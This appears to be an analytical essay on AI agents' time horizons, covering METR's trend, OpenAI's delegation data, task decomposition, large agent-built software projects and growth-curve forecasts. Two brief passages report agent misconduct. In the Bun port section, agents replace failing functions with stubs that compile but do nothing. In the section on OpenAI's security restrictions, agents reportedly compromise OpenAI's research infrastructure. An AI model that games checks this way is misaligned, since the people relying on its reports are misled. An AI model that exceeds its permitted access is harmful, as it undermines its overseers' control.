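Counting a job as a success only if nobody intervened also makes agents look weaker than a researcher may find them. Some interventions rescue a failing agent, but in others the researcher may only be adding a forgotten detail or changing the goal. In the earlier study, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs in the most recent six months involved at least one intervention. If exactly half of the successes still did in October, the unaided rate of 35% would correspond to 70% success with help. The unaided rate is the right one to compare with METR's benchmark because METR's agents get no help either,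 but they also receive complete instructions at the start.

Other choices probably make the agents look better than they are. The first study excluded uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to check. TechRadar also describes OpenAI's finding that apparently completed work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and a classifier that misses such mistakes would record the work as a success.

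These problems could plausibly make the gap several times smaller. They are unlikely to eliminate it, since METR also found a gap in its own tests on realistic work.

### Is the gap widening?

The answer depends on whether the apparent flattening of OpenAI's success curve between March and October is real. The curve seems flatter because success rose by 23 points in the shorter band and 22 in the longer one, where it had been much lower. One can accept the change and fit each month separately, or treat it as noise and give both months the same steepness.

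| Quantity | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, months fitted separately | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 50% horizon, same steepness | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, months fitted separately | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, same steepness | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |
| METR's longest 50% horizon | 12 h (Opus 4.6) | about 40 h (GPT-6 Astra) | about 4 months |

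At a 50% success rate, the gap either grew from 14-fold to 18-fold or shrank from about 20-fold to 16-fold. Neither change means much, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, and the October figure comes from a different task suite. The 50% horizons are therefore consistent with a constant gap, as the constant-factor hypothesis predicts.

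At 80%, the separate fits agree with Naam. The flatter October curve gives 16 minutes, the same as his figure, whereas the fit with the same steepness in both months gives 28 minutes. Without his upward adjustment, Naam's figure would be lower than both. So the flattening may well be a real feature of the data, though it doesn't necessarily reflect the agents' ability.

If 10% of requests are too vague or too poorly supported by tools for any agent to complete, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If that share rises to 15%, it has to succeed at 94%. If the 50% horizon on the remaining requests is five times the 80% horizon, this rise would cut the overall 80% horizon by more than half, offsetting more than a doubling of the agent's horizon on those requests. It would cut the overall 50% horizon by only about 14%.

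A fixed share of hopeless requests would lower the 80% horizon without slowing its growth, so Naam's argument fails only if that share rose. It could have risen as people used agents more. According to OpenAI's figures, by October researchers were running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per person per day, 11 times as much as in May. People who start agents that freely may well write less careful requests and try jobs they expect to fail.

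The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the higher success rates. The mix of work has also changed. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which they later did best. If monitoring, with 79% success, rose from 10% to 30% of all requests while success on everything else stayed at 35%, overall success would rise from 39% to 48% with no improvement in the agents.

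But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If jobs of a given length are becoming harder, the series understates progress. Sorting requests by length doesn't correct for either change, because different kinds of work of the same length vary so much in difficulty. OpenAI could separate changes in the models' ability from changes in what researchers delegate by giving old and new models the same past requests.

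Security restrictions at OpenAI may also complicate Naam's comparison of the months from June to October. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It shut down the service that hosted its training environments and restored it with significant restrictions. From 7 August, it allowed Astra to run only in higher-security environments. These measures targeted model training, and OpenAI doesn't report their effect on success rates. They could still have interrupted agents' access to tools or kept the strongest model away from some everyday work.

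The series therefore weakly supports a constant gap. The 50% horizon, which is less sensitive to bad requests than the 80% horizon, grew at about the benchmark's pace. But the evidence is only four percentages from seven months at one company, whose staff kept changing what they asked for. Naam's widening gap remains possible, especially for anyone who needs agents to be reliable.

### Anthropic's index and an outside test

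Anthropic's closest equivalent is an index that estimates the share of all its AI research and development that Claude "leads", weighted by human working time. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index avoids the problem of delegation, but it can't be converted into a horizon. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

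The index covers all the work, so researchers can't raise it by withholding jobs that Claude would fail. However, Claude supplies some of the ratings, and the share of work above a fixed standard can rise abruptly even if ability improves smoothly. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR examined internal records to assess research speed at Anthropic, but The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

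An outside test of open-ended research supports the view of OpenAI's staff that agents lack research judgment. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team including Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers to answer. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them.

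The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the questions, so a model with a benchmark horizon of days would not be expected to match them. But both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of time or money.

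## Can a month-long project be split into tasks that agents already handle?

Agents have built or copied large programs by doing many short tasks, mostly where a specification, a working program or a large test suite already existed. For other projects, success depends on how well someone plans the tasks and how reliably someone checks the results.

### Tickets, and the work of writing them

Software teams usually divide a project into tickets that take a few hours or days, and several people work on different tickets at once. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week is already longer than most tickets take. If dividing a project takes little effort, teams don't have to wait for agents with a one-month horizon, and the forecast date is too late.

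METR's definition of a task excludes work that is trivial to split. The disagreement is about projects that only someone who understands them well can split.

Splitting a month-long project into tasks is itself skilled work, because the planner has to decide which parts the program needs, what each part may assume about the others, and which to build first. Suppose a team building a booking system decides on the first day to store times without time zones. Every task can pass its own tests for three weeks, until someone tries to book from another country and the team has to change half of the finished parts. Avoiding a mistake that takes weeks to appear requires some of the long-range ability that splitting the project was supposed to make unnecessary.

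Knowledge also gets lost whenever work changes hands. Whoever takes ticket 40 may not know why the person on ticket 12 rejected the obvious approach, and may try it again.

### The arithmetic of 160 subtasks

Suppose a month-long project consists of 160 one-hour subtasks, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, which is about the best one could expect now. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts 98% success on one-hour tasks, and a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons predicts 96%.

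At a 98% success rate per subtask, the chance that all 160 subtasks come out right is 0.98^160, or about 4%. On average, about three of them are faulty. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that did the whole project in one run would have the same 4% chance. Splitting the work doesn't by itself improve these odds, but it lets someone check each piece and have the agent redo the faulty ones.

Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *d* the share of failures that the check catches. With one retry after each failure caught, a subtask ends up right with probability

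*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

| Share of failures caught | Faulty subtasks after one retry | Chance that all 160 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% |
| Half | 1.02% | 19% |
| 80% | 0.43% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.14% | 80% |
| All | 0.04% | 94% |

Better checking helps more than a better agent here. If the check misses half of the agent's failures, the project has a 19% chance of success. Halving the agent's failure rate raises that chance to 44%, while keeping the same agent and catching 95% of its failures raises it to 80%.

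A check that misses half of the failures isn't unusually bad. Project maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers reject half of those solutions, then 30% of its solutions fail the tests and another 35% pass but are unacceptable, so the tests miss more than half of the failures.

The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is too generous because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If half of the failures come from subtasks the agent can't do at all, even a perfect check with one retry gives only about a 20% chance of completing the project. But a perfect check also identifies the subtasks that still need work, on average one or two. A person could do those in an hour or two, but with a poor check they wouldn't know which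 subtasks had failed.

Requiring all 160 subtasks to be right is too strict for most software, since companies ship programs with bugs and fix them later. But the calculation also leaves out faults that arise between parts. The 160 parts form 12,720 pairs, so if one pair in a thousand conflicts, the project has about 13 faults that testing each part separately can't reveal.

The 98% success rate also comes from a benchmark. Extrapolating the success rates in OpenAI's records of real requests down to one-hour jobs gives about 63%. At that rate, about 60 of the 160 subtasks would fail on the first attempt, and checking and repairing them would be a large job.

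### Ten-minute programmers and a million-step puzzle

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, used a game called relay programming to test splitting tasks among people. A team tries to solve a hard programming problem, but each player may work on it for only ten minutes before the next one takes over. A typical problem might take one good programmer five hours, so a team would need at least 30 turns.

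One player compared the experience to returning to a problem after putting it aside. Without good notes on what had been tried and what to do next, a player had to work it out again. If that takes four minutes of each ten-minute turn, the five-hour problem needs 50 turns instead of 30. Four minutes would be only 7% of a one-hour ticket. Relay programming is therefore a much harsher test than dividing a project among agents that can work for hours, though a newcomer to a month-old project needs more than four minutes to understand it.

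Crowdsourced programming relies on similar handovers. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes how workers take over partly finished code and continue or revise it according to their own plans. They also review one another's contributions, and a preconfigured environment saves them setup time. Reviews can catch bad contributions, but they don't ensure that everyone follows the same plan.

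*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests an extreme form of task division, in which each step is a single move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million. For each move, the system sampled several answers from a language model and counted them as votes. It finished without an error even though it simply accepted the first move to get three votes. A few moves needed more than five rounds of voting.

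Voting is effective because it multiplies small error rates together. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If its errors are independent, a wrong move reaches three votes before the right move does only about once in 100 million moves.

Software work rarely meets the conditions for this. Each move in the puzzle has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes, but two good solutions to a ticket seldom contain the same code. The puzzle also comes divided into moves, and its rules never change. The result shows that the length of a chain of steps isn't an obstacle in itself if each step is tiny and its answers are easy to compare, but it doesn't test whether agents can plan the steps.

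An agent's errors may not be independent either, because an agent on a long task sees its earlier mistakes and may build on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies long execution on a synthetic task, with both standard and reasoning models. If a first mistake doubled the failure rate on every later subtask, the average number of faulty subtasks in the example would rise from 3.2 to 5.4. Dividing the project offers some protection, because a fresh agent that sees only accepted work can't copy mistakes from rejected attempts, though it has to learn the project again.

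### Four large builds

In the first half of 2026, agents worked on several programs far larger than anything in METR's suite. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working for weeks on projects that included a web browser. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, models recreate existing programs.

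| Project | Size | Working time | Cost of model use | Estimated human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | – |
| Browser | over 1 million lines | close to a week | trillions of tokens | months for a team |
| Bun port | 535,496 lines translated | 11 days | about $165,000 | 3 engineers for a year |
| gotree, a MirrorCode program | original of about 16,000 lines | 14 hours | $251 | 2–17 weeks |

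The human figures are estimates by the people who ran the projects, since nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor, over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each agent claimed a problem by writing a text file to a shared folder, fixed the problem, merged its changes with the others' work and released the claim. A new session then started with no memory of the last. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem.

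InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies its claim with "almost". Carlini didn't steer the agents from one task to the next, but he put most of his effort into the environment they worked in. He found good test suites, wrote programs to check results, and watched for mistakes so that he could design new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he built a system that tested every change before it could go in.

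The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking other parts of the compiler. The agents could still do individual tickets, but the program had become too interconnected for them to change one part safely.

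Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the developer and blogger Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner thought that AI automates implementation, which makes design and the long-term care of a program more important.

Cursor had agents divide the work of building a browser into tasks, although it had first suspected that planning ahead would be too rigid for a large project. In the eventual design, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, used this swarm of agents to build the browser, FastRender, from scratch (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

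At the average price per token in the compiler and Bun projects, a trillion tokens would cost between $2 million and $9 million, although prices vary a lot between models. Of the four builds, the browser is the most relevant to planning but the weakest evidence of success, because line and token counts measure how much the agents wrote, not how well the browser works.

Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He wanted to port Bun from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. For the port, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 agents running at once.

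Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, and had it write the results into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so that the translator's reasoning couldn't bias them toward accepting it. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

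Within about two minutes of the full run, agents were using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get every part to compile, they replaced failing functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

In Bun's Rust rewrite, agents wrote the code in about two days and spent the other nine getting the pieces to compile, run and pass the tests together, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 units. He had rearranged the old code for this beforehand, but not thoroughly enough, so many units still had circular dependencies after the translation. Removing these revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The design error was made early and surfaced late, but 64 agents with a compiler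 to check their work could fix it quickly.

The finished port passed all of Bun's roughly 60,000 tests on every platform, and Sumner says no tests were removed or skipped. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from an instruction inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of released versions, so the code worked for developers but failed for users. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Code already contains the Rust version, which means it runs on millions of devices.

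If three engineers would have needed a year, the port replaced about 36 work-months. Spread over 1,448 files, that comes to about four hours per file, and each file came with a precise model of what the new code should do. Much of the port was therefore closer to many short tasks than to one long one, so it doesn't show that the agents had a 36-month horizon.

In each MirrorCode task, an agent has to recreate one of 25 existing programs in a specified programming language without seeing the program's source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and use some of the tests, but Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average. The agent has no internet access and has to design the new program's structure itself. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

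Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, though it doesn't strictly count as a solution. In April, Epoch AI had reported that Opus 4.6 could recreate the same program. The task would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, which is 7 to 57 times Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite. A single success doesn't establish a 50% success rate, but the difference suggests that horizons are much longer on work with a complete specification and instant feedback.

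These runs used one agent in a simple loop instead of a team. When the agent's working record became too long, the software compressed it and the agent carried on, in effect handing the work over to itself. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, relays an estimate that the best models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

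The models have probably seen the original programs in training, since all but a few are public. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models succeeded on some programs where there was no sign of it and failed on others where there was. So memorization can't explain all the results, but it may have raised the scores.

### What the projects started with

All four projects had a detailed description of the finished product before any agent began. The Bun port had the old source code and a large test suite. MirrorCode supplies a working program to imitate. C compilers have public test suites and decades of other compilers to compare with. Published web standards and existing browsers define how a browser should behave.

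This material supplied much of the plan. In the Bun port, the work queue was first a list of files, then compiler errors, then failing tests. The material also provided the checks, which determine the result of the calculation for the 160 subtasks. When a check runs in seconds, agents can also retry as often as they need to.

In the compiler project, the agents could easily divide the work while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each could work on a different one. Building Linux, however, was one giant task with no ready-made division. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so using 16 agents was no better than using one.

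Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as a reference. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler handle the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, and agents could narrow it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique. A person devised this way of dividing the work, and it worked only because a finished compiler already existed.

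Some commercial work does start with this much material. Companies move old programs to new languages, replace outdated systems and write their own versions of existing tools. Lattner expects rewriting and translation to become routine work for AI. On projects like these, a good engineer with many agents can already do far more than a month's work in a month, and the quality of the tests may matter more than whether agents have reached a month-long horizon.

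Other projects begin with a vague request. Someone has to find out what users need, choose between conflicting wishes and recognize a bad design before 50 tickets depend on it. None of the four builds tested whether agents can do this. They also did little to test whether agents can maintain software for years, although Bun's developers now have agents propose fixes for bugs that automated tests find, and people review the fixes.

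In a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode had turned out not to be very representative of the existing tasks in METR's suite, and seemed partly saturated before it was finished. Another commenter wrote that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. If so, MirrorCode's long, self-contained programs represent an unusual part of long work.

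### Tests with fewer aids

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks that, like MirrorCode's, require an agent to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy it can run. Unlike in MirrorCode, the agent never sees any of the tests. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a large video-processing program, and have a median length of 8,635 lines.

None of the nine models fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. It also led MirrorCode with 56%.

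Budgets may explain part of the difference. Opus 4.7 runs cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench, compared with $251 on gotree. But the ProgramBench agents could have worked for much longer. They had up to 1,000 steps and six hours, and Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 model calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls at a cost of $27.09 and did slightly worse. The agents probably stopped early partly because they had no list of failing tests to show them what was missing. They could have made one by comparing their program with the original, but that takes planning and persistence.

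Yang and colleagues found that models, unlike human programmers, tended to put a whole program in one file and write longer functions. This doesn't affect tests of the program's output, but it matters when a project is divided, because agents that have to change the same long file interfere with each other's work and a reviewer has more to read before approving a change.

Even ProgramBench gives agents a finished program to copy. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closer to ordinary development. Its tasks are changes to open-source projects, including security fixes and performance improvements. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which cover design and thoroughness as well as correct behavior, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

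| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also have stricter criteria, so size may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Cognition has an interest in how people measure coding agents because it sells one, Devin, but it reports that models still have trouble inferring what a user wants, respecting unwritten constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of their changes.

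Those are the abilities a planner needs most. They also matter for single tickets, since an agent that misses an unwritten constraint can pass its own tests and leave a fault that surfaces in a later ticket. The scores are averages over many criteria, so they can't replace the 98% in the calculation. But the best agents score under 50% on individual changes judged by maintainers' standards, so a project of 160 such changes still needs people who know the code to review most of the work.

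## Can the exponential be expected to continue?

METR's trend is an empirical regularity. There is no agreed theory of why horizons double at a steady rate, so forecasters can't derive how long the doubling will continue. Instead, they choose a curve based mostly on what they think drives progress.

### Three curves

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time *D*. After *t* months the horizon is

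*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

On a superexponential curve, the doublings get faster. In the simplest version, each takes a fixed fraction *s* less time than the one before, so the first *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) / *s*.

With a 10% reduction, *s* is 0.1, and the doublings take *D*, 0.9*D*, 0.81*D* and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 10*D*. If the first takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after three years. An infinite horizon would mean that an agent's success rate stays above 50% however long the task is.

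A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling *K*:

*H* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

At the inflection point *t*₀, the horizon is half the ceiling, and the rate at which it gains hours starts to fall. Far below the ceiling, the curve is approximately exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/*r*.

The table applies the three curves to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months at the start.

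| Target horizon | Exponential | Superexponential, 10% reduction | Logistic, 1,000-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (about a work-month) | 7.2 months | 6.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 1,280 hours (about 8 work-months) | 18 months | 15 months | never |
| 40,960 hours (about 20 working years) | 36 months | 23 months | never |
| Infinite | never | 36 months | never |

Unless there is a ceiling just above today's horizons, the shape of the curve hardly matters for when the horizon reaches a work-month. That length is only two doublings away, so the curves' dates for it differ by about a month. The shape matters more for an 80% success rate or for messy work, which both require more doublings.

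### Why past results fit all three

The curves also overlap in the past. A slight bend is hard to see when the individual horizons are so uncertain.

Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that an exponential curve, a superexponential curve and a curve with a ceiling fitted the TH1.1 results equally well but gave different forecasts. The exponential and superexponential curves differed by ten months on when horizons reach one month, and by two and a half years on when they reach 125 years. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached one month.

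Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but fitting it to the data left his initial estimate of that date unchanged. Adding METR's models back to 2019 didn't help distinguish the curves either, though it revealed a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

The choice of curve can reverse the conclusion. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* reports that METR found a logistic curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but the paper's own logistic fit puts it in the past. The paper's claim is risky because a horizon on a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. If the inflection had come by the time Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, for example, the ceiling would be no higher than 24 hours, well below GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week.

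The paper also proposes a model that treats base and reasoning capabilities separately, and this model is harder to dismiss. Each new training method could follow its own S-curve, with the next one starting before the last has flattened. The combined curve could look exponential for years. Reasoning models are consistent with this, since they arrived after horizons had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If this model is right, the trend continues only as long as developers keep finding new methods before the existing ones level off.

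### The dispute over AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used a superexponential curve in part of its 2025 timelines forecast, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected that this curve reaches infinity on nearly the same date whatever the starting horizon. The objection is correct, because the time to infinity is 10 × *D*, which doesn't depend on *H*₀. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, an agent with a one-second horizon could do tasks of any length within three years, and so could an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

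titotal also argued that the curve didn't match METR's historical data. Members of the project defended their approach on the grounds that they had put some probability on an exponential as well, and that new models were already above the exponential trend.

Later results allow a rough check of the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Horizons doubled about 16 times in 91 months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to a work week for GPT-6 Astra. If the latest doubling took 3.6 months, a 10% reduction per doubling would mean that those 16 doublings took 142 months. A reduction of about 5.5% matches the actual 91 months. At that rate, the extrapolated horizon would become infinite after more than five years instead of three.

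So titotal was right that a 10% reduction is too steep for the whole record, and the project was right that growth has been faster than a single exponential. But a one-time increase in the growth rate in 2024 would also explain the 16 doublings, and it implies no further acceleration. The data don't show whether growth accelerated continually or sped up once, as Epoch AI's comparison of curves also found.

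### Are very long tasks much harder than long ones?

The main argument for a superexponential curve is independent of the fit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that AI systems need general planning and error-correction skills to complete tasks that take several weeks, and that once they have those skills, they should also be able to complete tasks that take several months.

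The ability to recover from errors matters most for longer projects. If every mistake is permanent, doubling a project's length doubles the chances to ruin it, but an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can work for extra months with little added risk. To go from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour ones, an agent has to learn to plan, test and keep track of what it has done. It isn't obvious what else it would have to learn to go from a six-month project to a twelve-month one.

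In its January note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR says there is a good argument that horizons must grow superexponentially at some point if an AI system with fully general abilities is ever to exist, because such a system would have an infinite horizon. But METR says there is little data on how strong this effect will be.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. The AI Futures Project's newer model has a parameter, *d*, for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. A value of 1 gives an exponential, and lower values give a superexponential. Picking the default of 0.92 over 1 is mostly guesswork, but *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising *d* to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of parameters, raising it from 0.85 to 1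 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

The argument also assumes that longer projects are just more of the same work, but they tend to be messier, and their feedback arrives later. A developer can train a model on thousands of one-hour tasks in the time it takes to find out whether one product design was a mistake.

Another version of the argument changes what the horizon measures. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an agent can fall short of a fixed 50% success rate at some length and still do better than people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares agents with people's success rates, and argues that this human-relative horizon is growing hyperbolically, toward infinity at a finite date. It accepts that METR's measure is probably growing exponentially. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as agents are more reliable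 than people at every length, even if they still fail most very long tasks. It can be used to estimate when agents will match contractors, but an employer who needs a finished project still cares about the success rate itself.

### What happens if computing power grows more slowly?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that relates horizons to computing power, or compute, which has also grown exponentially since 2019.

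In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and further improvements get harder to find. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth as well, and

growth rate of horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute.

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra training compute, *λ* measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. By these estimates, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, the horizon becomes nearly eight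 times as long once algorithms have fully improved in response.

Since *γ*, *λ* and *β* are constants, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes, over about four orders of magnitude. A shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, because they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and the lines flattened slightly at the top.

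In OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. With these forecasts as input, the model moves a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the period of slower growth. If the slight flattening in the test is real, each gain takes more compute than the last, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years later than on the simple trend, instead of two.

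Horizons have already exceeded these projections, which started from a seven-month doubling time. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a work week in September 2026. At the recent pace, horizons would double twice more, to a work-month, before compute growth slows in 2028. A slowdown would still delay targets several more doublings away, such as month-long projects with high reliability and little outside help.

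The model's most questionable assumption is that compute limits research and labor doesn't. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation doesn't cover AI systems doing the researchers' work.

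### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR examined that possibility at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

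METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks. The main published measurement behind this finding is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

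METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. That conflicts with a strict reading of the compute model, in which capability can't grow twice as fast unless compute does. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The AI systems mostly assist Anthropic's researchers and rarely make fully autonomous contributions.

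Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess because of Anthropic's redactions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. One point in METR's favor is that, according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

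The published index scores are consistent with a smaller effect. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Toby Ord reaches the same figure of 1.4 in another way. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, relays his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump makes the later line less steep. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) informally redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

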